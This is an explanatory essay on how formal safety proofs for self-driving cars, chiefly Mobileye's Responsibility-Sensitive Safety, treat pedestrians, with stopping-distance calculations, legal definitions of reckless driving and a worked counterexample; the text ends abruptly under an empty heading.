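# Pedestrian assumptions in formal safety proofs for self-driving cars

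## What a safety proof for a car claims and what it takes for granted

To persuade regulators and the public that self-driving cars are safe, their makers rely mostly on statistics, such as miles driven, hours in a simulator, and the number of times a safety driver had to step in. A formal safety proof is instead a mathematical argument about a model of the car and the traffic around it. It shows that a car following stated rules within that model does not collide, or does not cause a collision.

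Most later work discusses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of careful driving from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) explain why a company would want a safety proof. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours and suppose that society will want machines to do a thousand times better. To show that by driving alone, a company would need about a billion hours on the road, or roughly 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. A proof doesn't require that mileage, but it does require assumptions, and in a town some of the hardest to get right are about pedestrians.

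### The conditional form

Every proof of this kind shows that if its assumptions hold and the car follows the rules, then no collision of a stated kind occurs.

In RSS, as Hasuo describes it in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), each safety rule pairs a condition with a proper response. The car can check the condition from present positions and speeds, for example by testing whether the gap ahead exceeds a set distance. The proper response is how the car must brake or steer once the gap is no longer safe. Whoever writes the rule must prove that no collision follows if the car starts its proper response while the condition still holds. This is useful because the car can then tell from this check whether it can still avoid a collision. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) states the same requirement as a one-line lemma called "conditional safety".

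Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to extend the proof from one safe braking manoeuvre to a whole journey. The car sets off only from a safe state. Either that state lasts, or at some moment it becomes dangerous and the car begins its proper response, which brings it to safety or to a standstill without a collision. The argument then repeats for as long as the car drives. The theorem covers compliant cars, meaning cars that obey every constraint of such a model, and only while the assumptions hold.

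### The kinds of assumption

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) lists three things that designers of such proofs usually assume are known: the state of the world around the vehicle, the actions available to every other agent, and equations of motion accurate enough to predict the effects of those actions. For a car, the list should also include the layout of the road.

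Even the assumptions about the vehicle's physics, which seem the safest of these, cause problems. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the RSS equation for following distance as part of a joint project to check RSS from outside the company. Braking depends on the friction between tyre and road, the slope, and how much of the tyres' grip the car is already using to turn. Hot or wet brakes weaken it further. A safe gap on flat, dry pavement may be far too short on an icy hill, but a car that always kept the longer gap would be too cautious for anyone to want to ride in.

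A proof typically assumes that the positions and speeds of all relevant objects are known within some margin of error, but a real car has to work them out from cameras, radar and laser scanners. Koopman and colleagues point out that any run of sensor readings has a tiny chance of being wildly wrong, so no proof about a physical car can be perfect.

Assumptions about road layout get less attention. RSS describes a road as a set of routes with known geometry. Where two routes cross, one may have priority (right of way). Pedestrians have routes too, such as a pavement or a zebra crossing. RSS can determine who should yield only if the routes, their geometry and their priority are all correct in the model.

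A proof also relies on behavioural assumptions, which are limits it places on what other road users will do, such as that a driver ahead will not brake harder than a given rate, a pedestrian will not run faster than a given speed, or a person on the pavement will stay there. The model may allow other people many choices, but as Fulton and colleagues stress, it has to include every choice they might actually make, or the result means little.

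A proof can also depend on an unnoticed assumption. The original RSS argument for following distance assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car might. Koopman and colleagues considered the case where the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car waits half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The original formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car needs much less distance to stop. Yet the gap shrinks by a metre before it grows again, so a car following at half a metre would hit the front car before stopping. Koopman and colleagues extended the equation to cover such cases. Hasuo keeps the original equation and states the assumption explicitly, calling it crucial. Either repair is sound, but both require someone to notice the assumption.

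### Why the conduct of others has to come in

Caution alone cannot guarantee that a car avoids accidents, so a safety proof needs assumptions about how other road users behave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this early in their paper with a car in the middle of a highway, surrounded by other cars. If one of them swerves into it, the car can do nothing to prevent the collision. They remark that it could avoid being in this position only by staying in the parking lot. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it, and no such action exists on a busy road.

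Pedestrians raise the same problem in a form that needs only one other person. Let v be the car's speed, b the rate at which its brakes reduce that speed, and ρ its response time, the delay between a situation becoming dangerous and the start of braking. During the response time the car keeps its speed and covers a distance vρ. Braking steadily from v to zero takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b). The stopping distance is therefore

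vρ + v²/(2b).

With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², the formula gives these values:

| Speed | Covered before braking starts | Covered while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 6.9 m | 12.1 m | 19.0 m |
| 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) | 2.8 m | 1.9 m | 4.7 m |
| 5 km/h (1.4 m/s) | 0.7 m | 0.1 m | 0.8 m |

The RSS safe distance (the smallest gap at which a collision is avoidable if everyone stays within the assumed limits) reduces to this formula when the obstacle stands still and the car does not speed up during its response time. RSS also allows for a car that is accelerating when the danger appears, and at 2 m/s² of acceleration the 50 km/h figure rises from 19 m to about 21 m. The braking value has a larger effect. Braking at 8 m/s² is a hard emergency stop. Comfortable braking is 4 m/s² in the sample values that Hasuo quotes, and this raises the distance from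 19 m to 31 m, so 19 m is a favourable figure for the car.

If a pedestrian steps off the kerb ten metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the car cannot brake in time, and it may have no room to steer around her. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance quickly, because the braking part of it grows with the square of the speed. At 20 km/h, the car needs a quarter of the distance to stop. But the distance reaches zero only when the car is stationary. Even at walking pace a car needs most of a metre, and people on a narrow pavement stand closer than that to passing traffic.

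A designer who wants the car to move among people must therefore assume something about how they will behave, and any assumption is a compromise between safety and keeping traffic moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss this compromise for braking. If the rear car allows for extremely hard braking by the car in front, the assumption will almost never fail, but the rear car must stay so far back that traffic cannot flow. At the extreme, it must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They conclude that regulators should set the assumed braking values, because these determine what any driver, human or robotic, may expect of others. Pedestrians present the same problem, since a car designed to expect that anyone on the pavement might dash out at any moment will crawl down every busy street, while one designed to expect that nobody will can pass the safety test at 50 km/h however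 crowded the pavement is.

### No collisions, no blame, and careful driving

In discussions of provable safety, people mix up three claims: that the car will have no collisions, that it will cause none, and that it will drive carefully.

Nobody can prove that a car in real traffic will have no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim instead that there would be none if every road user followed their model. Hasuo warns that zero accidents is unrealistic because human drivers will not follow it.

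The stated aim of RSS is that the car should never be part of the cause of an accident. Whether a car meets this aim depends on what counts as a cause. RSS assigns responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly, so the behavioural assumptions are premises of the proof and also determine when the other party is to blame. Hasuo gives the example of a comet that hits the car in front and stops it dead. The proof for following another car excludes this possibility, and if it happened, nobody would blame the car behind. He observes that similar reasoning applies to another driver's reckless cut-in. The argument is less convincing for a child running after a ball, because drivers can anticipate children in a way that they cannot anticipate comets. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, a survey by Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), sensibly lists whether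 a collision was avoidable and who is liable for it as two separate problems in certifying a car.

Whether a car drives carefully depends on how it responds to risks, including those that never lead to harm. Mobileye wants careful driving too. It presents RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, and it wants the car to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. But it grants that what counts as careful follows social norms, which shift over time and which courts gradually clarify, and no theorem can establish that a given set of numbers matches those norms.

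### What reckless driving means

In California, a driver can be guilty of reckless driving without causing a crash or meaning to do damage. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2200. Reckless Driving* (2025), a standard jury instruction, the prosecution must prove that the defendant drove with "wanton disregard" for safety, meaning that the driver was aware of creating "a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm" and intentionally ignored it. Breaking the speed limit does not by itself prove wanton disregard; the jury weighs the speed together with the circumstances. Gross negligence is not enough either, according to the instruction's notes. The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §17c-5-3* uses similar wording, "willful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons or property".

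Awareness is an awkward test to apply to software, but the British offence of dangerous driving offers a substitute. Under the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a person drives dangerously if the driving falls "far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver" and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The central test compares the driving with an outside standard, though it also takes account of anything the driver is shown to have known. *Road Traffic*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service for England and Wales, applies the same standard to careless driving, which need only fall below it rather than far below it.

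*The Wreckage of Recklessness*, a law review article on American tort law, argues that courts have never consistently applied the standard definition of recklessness, which is conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm. For a car without a human driver, a workable definition of reckless driving is driving that disregards a substantial, foreseeable and easily avoidable risk to others, whether or not a collision follows. This definition replaces awareness with foreseeability, which is close to the British test, and interprets "unjustifiable" as easily avoidable. For example, slowing down can be an easy way to avoid a risk, since covering fifty metres at 20 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes only about five seconds longer.

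A driver can be at fault for a crash without having been reckless, for example by misjudging a parking space and denting another car. Speeding past a school gate as the children come out is reckless even if every child stays on the pavement. If a child does run out where cars have priority, a rule based only on priority will assign the blame to the child without settling whether the driver should have been going that fast.

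### When an assumption is false

Suppose a model includes the assumption that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there. A car passes at 50 km/h, and a man steps off the kerb fifteen metres ahead. The car brakes exactly as its rules require and hits him at about 29 km/h. The theorem is still correct, but it applies only where people in his position stay on the pavement, so it doesn't cover this collision. To refute it, a critic would have to find a collision of the kind it rules out in a case where every assumption holds, which is much harder.

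Mobileye acknowledges that if the car in front brakes harder than the maximum its proof assumes, the induction breaks and there might be an accident. How much that matters depends on how often it happens. Koopman and colleagues note that a limit on other cars' braking might hold most but perhaps not all of the time. They object to calling a value the worst case when it is only very probable, since this "simply buries the problem". They propose dividing driving conditions into small domains, proving safety outright within each, and accounting separately for the chance that the car has picked the wrong domain.

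The same reasoning applies to pedestrians. In any given hour, the chance that a compliant car has a collision of the kind the theorem covers is at most the chance that some assumption fails in that hour. If people near the car break a behavioural assumption once in a thousand hours, the proof alone guarantees only a rate of at most one such collision per thousand hours, far from the target of one fatality per billion hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set. Most of those lapses will end harmlessly because the car is far enough away or the pedestrian jumps back, but the theorem does not cover such luck or good engineering. A defender of RSS can answer that the car did not cause the remaining collisions. That may well be right under the model's definition of cause, but it does not show that the car was driving carefully.

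## What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes about pedestrians

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is mainly a theory about cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cover pedestrians in two short sections of version 6 of their paper (October 2018), where they adapt their definitions for vehicles.

### Five rules and the formulas behind them

Mobileye sums up RSS in five rules:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into whoever is ahead.
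2. Never make a reckless cut-in, which means swerving into another road user's path with too little room.
3. Treat priority over others as something "given, not taken".
4. Drive with extra care wherever something blocks the view.
5. Prevent a collision whenever this is possible without bringing about a different one.

Hasuo separates informal principles of this sort from the mathematical safety rules that a computer can check. A proof uses the principles as assumptions about how vehicles behave. The rule against reckless cut-ins therefore forbids a compliant car from swerving in front of other people, and also justifies assuming that they will not swerve in front of it.

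The mathematics behind the rule about hitting someone from behind is a formula for the safe distance. Let the rear car drive at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that anyone should expect of it. The rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time ρ, and then brakes at only b_min, the gentlest braking that counts as a proper response. The gap must be at least

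v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The positive terms add up to the distance that the rear car needs to stop, and the subtracted term is the distance that the front car covers while stopping. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking between 4 and 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 23 m.

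A similar formula covers the sideways gap, with a small margin for cars weaving within their lanes. A situation is dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways gaps are both too small. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no lengthwise gap, but they are safe while they have enough room sideways. If one drifts towards the other, its proper response is to stop drifting. A car that comes too close behind another in the same lane has to brake.

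Where two routes cross, the distance is safe as long as the party without priority could still stop before entering the other's route. If that party then fails to stop, it alone has the duty to brake, and the party with priority may drive normally. The phrase "given, not taken" means that the car with priority must still brake if someone has already entered the crossing far enough ahead for it to stop. This applies, for example, when a driver has a green light but another car is stuck in the junction.

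### What the proof needs from everyone

The induction behind RSS covers dangerous moments that follow one another, but a car in traffic may be too close to several road users at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle this by defining the proper response relative to the car's own route, so the car brakes along the route and stops drifting across it. If the response depended on where the other road user was, a car with one neighbour too close on the left and another too close on the right might have to steer both ways at once. Under their definition, the car can check each road user separately and obey all the resulting limits together.

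The main result of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, called "Utopia is possible", is that no collisions can occur if all road agents comply with the proper response rules. For agents who cannot see each other, the proof uses induction on the distance between them. The base case is that two agents ten centimetres apart must be able to see each other. If two agents further apart cannot, the proof assumes that a third agent between them is blocking the view. This third agent is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so by induction it is already responding properly to both. The proof uses this to derive that the outer two also respond properly to each other.

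The proof as written does not deal separately with walls or hedges, which have no duties to anyone, but that gap looks easy to fill. The rules also forbid road users from emerging from out of view in ways that others are allowed to assume won't happen, so those assumptions are true if everyone complies.

The theorem assumes that pedestrians, like other road agents, comply with the rules. They have to react within the response time, stop at the assumed rate, keep out of routes where cars have priority, and never come out suddenly from behind something. The theorem therefore does not cover traffic in which a four-year-old who doesn't know these rules runs into the road.

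An earlier version of the paper contains a theorem, better suited to mixed traffic, that a car will never be responsible for an accident if it reacts within ρ, stays within set limits on speed and acceleration, and always makes the proper response. For simplicity, the proof leaves out hidden road users and unstructured roads (those without clear lanes). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the extension to these cases "tedious but straightforward". They may well be right, but the written proof omits the cases that matter most for pedestrians. A child behind a parked car is a hidden road user, and the method for handling people on residential streets is the one for unstructured roads.

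### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want RSS to be sound, meaning that it agrees with how people interpret the duty of care, and useful, meaning that a car following it drives nimbly enough not to block traffic. In Remark 2 of version 6, they acknowledge that choosing the parameters involves a tradeoff between soundness and usefulness, and they want regulation to set the parameters.

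An earlier version of the RSS paper states that the limits on acceleration and braking "do not necessarily reflect a physical limitation". They are upper bounds on reasonable behaviour, and a driver who exceeds them at a dangerous moment immediately becomes responsible for the accident. Observation can therefore hardly refute them. For pedestrians, the paper's examples use a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², and a footnote estimates the sprinter Usain Bolt's at 3.09 m/s². A teenager who dashes into the road at 2.5 m/s² does not prove the limit wrong, because the limit does not describe physical ability. The car still hits her, but under RSS she is responsible for the collision.

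Koopman and colleagues criticise the parameters on physical grounds. Their examples of weak brakes and icy hills illustrate a general conflict between guaranteeing safety and keeping a car acceptably permissive, meaning free to operate without violating its safety constraints. They considered using statistical distributions in the RSS equations but chose small domains instead.

People on foot vary at least as much as vehicles and roads do. An adult watching the traffic and a toddler chasing a ball have different response times, and a single value cautious enough for the toddler would slow the car near everyone. A school street at the end of the afternoon could be a separate domain with its own values, but the car would then need a way to determine that it is on such a street and that school has just finished.

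### Routes and priority for people on foot

To apply RSS to a pedestrian, a designer adjusts the parameters, assigns her a route and decides whether that route has priority over the car's. The route is obvious on a zebra crossing or on a pavement beside a fast road. It isn't on a typical residential street, so RSS covers all the paths she might take, with a limit on how quickly she can change direction. It also assumes that in an emergency she continues in a straight line after the response time. If she is standing still, her possible routes lead in every direction.

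Priority depends on the type of road. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, and cars must yield to them. At a crossing with traffic lights, priority changes with the signal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe roads where cars have priority and drivers, by common sense, need not worry that someone on the pavement will suddenly run into the road. Even on these roads, cars must brake and let a pedestrian pass if she enters the road at a safe distance.

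This classification largely determines what the car may assume about pedestrians, but the paper gives examples of each kind of road rather than a test for telling them apart. A busy shopping street with flats above the shops and a primary school at one end has features of both. The car has to allow for people walking into its path if the street counts as residential, but may assume that they will stay on the pavement if it counts as a road where cars have priority.

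### The standing pedestrian and the runner

In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian is standing on a residential road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give her a response time of 0.5 s and a maximum acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², and report that her part of the safe distance is 50 cm. This matches the stopping part of the formula above. In the worst case, she starts moving just as the danger arises and accelerates for half a second, covering ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m and reaching 1 m/s. Stopping from that speed at 2 m/s² takes another 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m.

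The car must be able to stay outside a circle of radius 50 cm around the pedestrian, even if it accelerates during its response time before braking. A car that passes her in a straight line, with enough room for small steering changes, can meet this requirement at any speed.

The size of the circle depends heavily on how fast the pedestrian reacts. If she starts from rest and her acceleration and braking have the same limit a, the distance is aρ², where ρ is her response time. Doubling the response time from half a second to one second therefore increases the distance from 50 cm to 2 m. Half a second is a reasonable allowance for a person who is watching the car, but someone looking at a phone may not react at all before she is in the car's path.

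In another example, a pedestrian runs on a residential road at 10 km/h. Because RSS limits how sharply she can turn, the places she might reach form an isosceles triangle. Using the same parameters, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the height of this triangle at roughly 15 m. Cars should not enter her route within that distance of her. If a car enters it from further away, and she fails to stop and runs into the car, she is responsible.

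The formula gives a much smaller distance. A speed of 10 km/h is 2.78 m/s. During the response time the pedestrian covers 2.78 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.64 m and speeds up to 3.78 m/s. Stopping then takes 3.78²/(2 × 2) = 3.57 m, for a total of 5.2 m, or 5.0 m with the paper's rounded speed of 2.7 m/s. Both totals are about a third of the published 15 m, and the paper does not include the calculation behind that figure. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies RSS to a list of crash types from the US road safety regulator, also gives 15 m, again with the same parameters as for the standing pedestrian.

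The table gives the pedestrian's part of the safe distance by this formula, with acceleration and braking both at 2 m/s².

| Pedestrian's speed when the danger arises | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.5 m | 2.0 m |
| Walking at 5 km/h | 2.4 m | 5.3 m |
| Running at 10 km/h | 5.2 m | 9.5 m |

The discrepancy does not affect the theorem, because the proof does not depend on these particular values, and the published 15 m is the more cautious figure. But it matters if the distance is used as a threshold for blame. A car that crosses a runner's path 8 m ahead of her breaks the rule under the published distance but obeys it under the calculated one. At 10 km/h, she would reach the car's path in under three seconds.

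### The pavement and the red light

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian standing on the pavement at a zebra crossing, on a road where cars have priority. Her light is red, and a car is approaching on green. The car may drive on the assumption that she will stay where she is. If she steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, it must brake. If she steps out when it is closer than that and it hits her, the car is not responsible. They conclude that the car "can drive at a normal speed, without worrying about the pedestrian".

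At 50 km/h, the safe distance to a stationary obstacle is about 21 m if the car brakes at 8 m/s², and about 35 m if it brakes at 4 m/s². With the harder braking, the car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 25 m ahead, and the rules require it to. If she steps out 15 m ahead, the car hits her without having broken any rule.

The rule for crossing routes also covers a pedestrian who is still walking towards the kerb. According to the table, she needs 2.4 m to stop at 5 km/h, so the situation can become dangerous when she is closer than that to the car's route. Her proper response is then to brake. The car has priority and may carry on normally, although a human driver who saw her walking straight towards the road without looking up would probably ease off the accelerator.

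Mobileye's fifth rule softens this a little. In its guide, Mobileye expects a car to make a "minimal evasive effort", such as moderate braking, when someone else has created the danger. But this effort begins only once the danger exists, so it doesn't lower the speed at which the car approaches a crowded kerb, and that speed largely determines whether braking will be enough.

The priority clause also conflicts with a claim in the same guide. Mobileye explains that planning for the worst case removes the need to estimate what road users intend, and provides "a guarantee that applies regardless of the action of other road users". This is nearly right for a car ahead, since the following car is safe however hard the car ahead brakes, up to the assumed limit. But it is wrong for a person on the pavement. The worst case would be that she steps into the road, and RSS excludes this because she is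 expected to wait, which is an estimate of her intentions made once for a whole class of roads.

A defender can reply that the estimate is usually correct, and that traffic lights would serve little purpose if drivers had to ignore them. This is persuasive when the pedestrian faces a red light, because the signal gives her a reason to wait and the driver a reason to expect that she will. If she is on a pavement without a crossing, only common sense supports the assumption.

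Mobileye also claims that RSS will never clear its own car of blame where human judgement would hold the car at fault. No one can derive this claim from the formulas, so it has to be checked case by case. The guide tests it on scenarios from the regulator's list of 37, which together represent about 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles. It leaves out scenarios that do not arise between road users, such as vehicle failures, loss of control and crashes into stationary objects. For pedestrians, it considers a car that meets a pedestrian on a straight road away from junctions. The first step is to judge whether the car's speed was reasonable given the speed limit, the weather and any obstructions. This judgement can take careful driving into account, but the formulas do not determine what speed is reasonable.

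### Pedestrians whom the car cannot see

A car that assumed the worst about every hidden space could hardly move, because a vehicle might be approaching at any speed from behind each building. In section 3.9 of version 6, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out which possibilities a car may ignore. They start by defining the exposure time (Definition 23) as the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight between the car and the other road user. The ordinary rules apply from that moment on.

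Under Definition 24, the car may rule out an "unreasonable situation" before the exposure time, which means it may assume that a hidden road user has not been moving unreasonably fast, either along its route or sideways across it. The speed limits depend on the place, on who has priority and possibly on other conditions. A car edging out past a building then only has to allow for traffic moving at up to the highest reasonable speed.

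Definition 25 excludes situations that could arise only if somebody had already broken the rules. In the paper's example, a car follows another on a highway, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary car. The follower was allowed to assume that the driver in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. Without this assumption, a follower travelling at 30 m/s would have to stay about 45 m back, which people on highways do not do. If the follower hits the stationary car, there may be no clearly responsible party under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The same could be true if the swerve revealed a person who had fallen in the road.

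Definition 26 requires the car to respond properly to everyone it can see, and to anything that might be hidden and moving at any speed, unless that would be an unreasonable situation. The car must also not cause an unreasonable situation itself.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their treatment of hidden pedestrians on an example in which a vehicle behind a parked bus might pull out. They argue that pulling out would be improper, since the driver has not made sure that others can see him. A car passing the bus may therefore assume that nobody has done so, and does not have to slow down very much. They give one sentence to the case of a pedestrian who may jump into the road. They write that it works "in the same manner" and that the car can assume a hidden pedestrian will not perform a cut-in, meaning she will not move into the car's path from the side.

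The analogy is weak because a driver behind the bus is licensed and knows he must look before pulling out, while a child there may have just got off and be thinking only about getting across the street. The assumption also leaves out most of the danger to hidden pedestrians, because the passing car does not endanger a person who stays behind the bus.

The limits in Definition 24 vary with the place and with priority, so a designer could make the stricter assumption that hidden pedestrians on a residential street may run out at 10 km/h, and make the car slow down accordingly. The sentence about cut-ins contains no such exception. Two designers could both follow section 3.9 and produce cars that pass the same parked bus at very different speeds.

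### How the rule for hidden pedestrians changed

In earlier versions of the paper, the car was to blame for more collisions. In one early version, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues blamed the car for any collision with a pedestrian unless the pedestrian ran into the side of a car that was not moving sideways into her, she was moving faster than a set limit, or the car had stopped. Priority did not affect blame, so a car that hit the pedestrian at the red light would be to blame unless she had been running faster than the limit.

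A later version, still before version 6, explains why they wanted something looser. A child runs out at 10 km/h from behind a parked car, and the camera of an approaching car first sees him when it is less than 0.3 m short of his path. He cannot stop before he has crossed the road, so the car has to stop. Even at 1 m/s, it needs more than 0.4 m to do so. To be certain of stopping in time, it would have to drive below 1 m/s, slower than a person walks, even if it kept 5 m away from the parked cars. (Replacing the 15 m distance with 5.2 m barely changes this argument, since most cars pass closer than that.) They call such driving too defensive and unlike normal human behaviour.

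Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian if it did not accelerate during its response time, then braked properly, and its average speed between the exposure time and the collision was lower than the pedestrian's. Under these conditions, either the car is much slower than the pedestrian at impact, or both are moving very slowly.

They also derived a constant speed at which a car can be sure of meeting this test. For a car whose path runs a sideways distance x from the hiding place, and which brakes at b, the speed is

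b(−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x/b)).

This is the speed at which the stopping distance vρ + v²/(2b) equals x. A car that passes 2 m from a row of parked vehicles must be able to stop within 2 m. With a response time ρ of 0.5 s and braking b of 8 m/s², the car can drive at about 6 km/h with 1 m of clearance, 11 km/h with 2 m and 21 km/h with 5 m. To drive at 30 km/h it would need 8.5 m, more than most residential streets have. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described the result as allowing reasonably fast driving, but the permitted speed on a street lined with parked cars is very low.

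Version 6 of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety paper replaced the comparison of speeds with the assumption that the hidden pedestrian stays out of the car's way. Each revision gave the car more freedom beside parked vehicles. The early definition required the car to be ready for almost anything, and the speed comparison tied its speed to its clearance. Under the assumption in version 6, a hidden pedestrian does not limit the car's speed unless whoever sets the parameters adds a limit.

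### How Mobileye describes the rule today

Mobileye's public descriptions of RSS are closer to the older and stricter versions. On its website in August 2026, Mobileye illustrates limited visibility with a crowded school drop-off zone, where people instinctively drive with extra care because children act unpredictably and do not realise how little drivers can see. It wants self-driving cars to show similar caution. In explaining the five rules, Mobileye says it is not reasonable to expect pedestrians to jump into the road on a main thoroughfare, but it is reasonable near a school or in a neighbourhood, where drivers must take care as they pass parked cars.

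Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) gives an example close to the one in the paper. A driver with the right of way approaches an intersection that looks clear, but keeps a foot over the brake. This proves wise, because another driver fails to yield and a pedestrian then steps off the kerb from behind a parked vehicle. The sentence in version 6 would have allowed a compliant car to assume that the pedestrian would not step out.

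Elsewhere Mobileye describes RSS as a model that monitors the car's driving decisions and calculates a reasonable worst case for pedestrians who appear between parked cars. The car may, for instance, leave more room when passing parked vehicles. This is compatible with Definition 24 if the designer chooses suitable limits, and Mobileye may well do so for its own cars. But the limits depend on what the designer considers reasonable on that street, and a designer who chose laxer ones could claim the same proof.

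In the safety text on its website in August 2026, Mobileye argues that a safer driving policy is not always a better one. On a residential road with vehicles parked on both sides, the safest car would drive slowly enough to stop even for a child who rode out on a fast electric bike. No human drives that slowly, and a car that did would block the street. Society therefore decides how much "reasonable risk" it is willing to take.

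The argument is sound in ruling out the slowest speeds, since a car that never exceeds walking pace has little use as transport, but it doesn't justify normal speeds. Two metres from a row of parked cars, the earlier formula allowed about 11 km/h, while the assumption in version 6 allows any speed up to the limit. A careful driver outside a school would probably choose a speed in between.

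## How to construct a counterexample

In 2024 David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, used RSS as an example of provable safety in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. He was responding to people who doubt that proofs about AI systems can be useful once those systems act in the physical world. He suggested letting a neural network drive while simpler code, which engineers can verify, blocks any action that breaks the RSS rules. He originally claimed that if everyone on the road follows the rules, cars "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

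Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called Manheim's claim a total misrepresentation. He said it ignored things like slippery roads and misread road layouts, and he thought the rules did not mention pedestrians. Manheim pointed him to the RSS paper, which does. Habryka replied that its treatment was cursory and basically assumed that pedestrians follow RSS too. As far as he could tell, without having studied the formalism in detail, RSS was compatible with a car "driving extremely recklessly in a pedestrian environment" because it made false assumptions about how pedestrians behave. He said he could give a formal example and that Manheim probably could too. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" in his claim and added conditions, including that no pedestrian jumps out in front of the car away from a crossing. Neither of them posted an example, but the published rules contain enough detail to build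 one.

### The method

Another participant in the thread remarked that high-school physics is enough to describe a pedestrian who jumps out too late for any car to stop. That is true, but the most careful driver in the world would hit that pedestrian too. A counterexample to careful driving has to show that the compliant car was already taking a bad risk before anyone stepped out. It takes six steps:

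1. Choose one behavioural assumption.
2. Find a state, meaning a set of positions and speeds, that the rules permit only because of this assumption.
3. Choose some ordinary pedestrian behaviour that breaks the assumption.
4. Show that the response which the rules require comes too late.
5. Check that no other rule forbids the driving.
6. Show that the risk was foreseeable and cheap to avoid.

Constructing a counterexample is mostly arithmetic. Checking the other rules takes close reading because several of them overlap. RSS has no formula for deciding whether a risk was foreseeable and easy to avoid, so this takes judgement about the particular street.

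### A woman standing beside the car's path

A woman stands on a residential street, 0.6 m to the side of the strip of road that an approaching car will drive over. She is facing the road and reading her phone. The car is travelling at the speed limit of 50 km/h, and an oncoming van leaves it no room to swerve. When the car is 12 m away, she steps out. She accelerates at 2 m/s² to a walking pace of 1.4 m/s and does not stop.

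The pedestrian breaks the assumption that pedestrians react within half a second and then come to a halt. RSS's 50 cm circle around a standing pedestrian depends on this assumption, and the car's path runs 10 cm outside that circle. She keeps to the assumed limit on acceleration. If she had also stopped as assumed, she would have come to rest after 50 cm, still clear of the car.

She reaches walking pace after 1.4/2 = 0.7 s, by which time she has covered ½ × 2 × 0.7² = 0.49 m. The other 0.11 m takes her 0.08 s, so she enters the car's path after 0.78 s. The car, at 13.9 m/s, covers 6.9 m during its response time of 0.5 s and has 5.1 m left in which to brake. At 8 m/s² its speed when it reaches her is

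√(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 5.1) ≈ 10.6 m/s,

or about 38 km/h. Losing that much speed takes 0.4 s, so the car hits her about 0.9 s after she sets off, when she is 19 cm inside its path. At 20 km/h it would have stopped after 4.7 m, more than 7 m short of her.

This calculation slightly favours the car because it starts the response time at her first movement. According to the formula for her stopping distance, the situation becomes dangerous about 0.05 s later. A car whose response time started then would hit her at about 40 km/h.

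The example does not depend on the 12 m figure either. The front of the car can hit her if she steps out while the car is within a certain range of distances from her, and the impact is worst if she enters its path just as it arrives.

| Car's speed | Distance of the car when she steps out | Highest speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 10.5 to 19.0 m | 42 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 6.2 to 8.5 m | 22 km/h |
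| 20 km/h | 4.0 to 4.7 m | 12 km/h |

A car travelling at 20 km/h can therefore still hit the pedestrian, but only if she sets off within a window of about a tenth of a second. At 50 km/h the window is six tenths of a second.

### Whether the rules allow the pass

In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' standing-pedestrian example, the car may pass at any speed because it stays on a straight line 10 cm outside the circle.

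A strict reading of the priority rule gives the opposite answer. Under item 1 of Definition 17, the car, which lacks priority on a residential street, must be able to stop before entering the pedestrian's route. Her possible routes lead in every direction and cover the whole width of the street, so the car could not pass without entering one and would have to wait until she left. This reading rules out the counterexample, but it cannot be the intended one, because the model is meant to allow nimble driving and a car that obeyed this rule would get stuck behind anyone who stopped to chat at the roadside.

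Under item 3 of Definition 17, a distance is also safe if the two parties cannot reach the same point at the same time when both respond properly. A woman who stops within 50 cm never reaches the car's path, so item 3 permits the pass, which agrees with the paper's example.

### Allowing for the car's own steering

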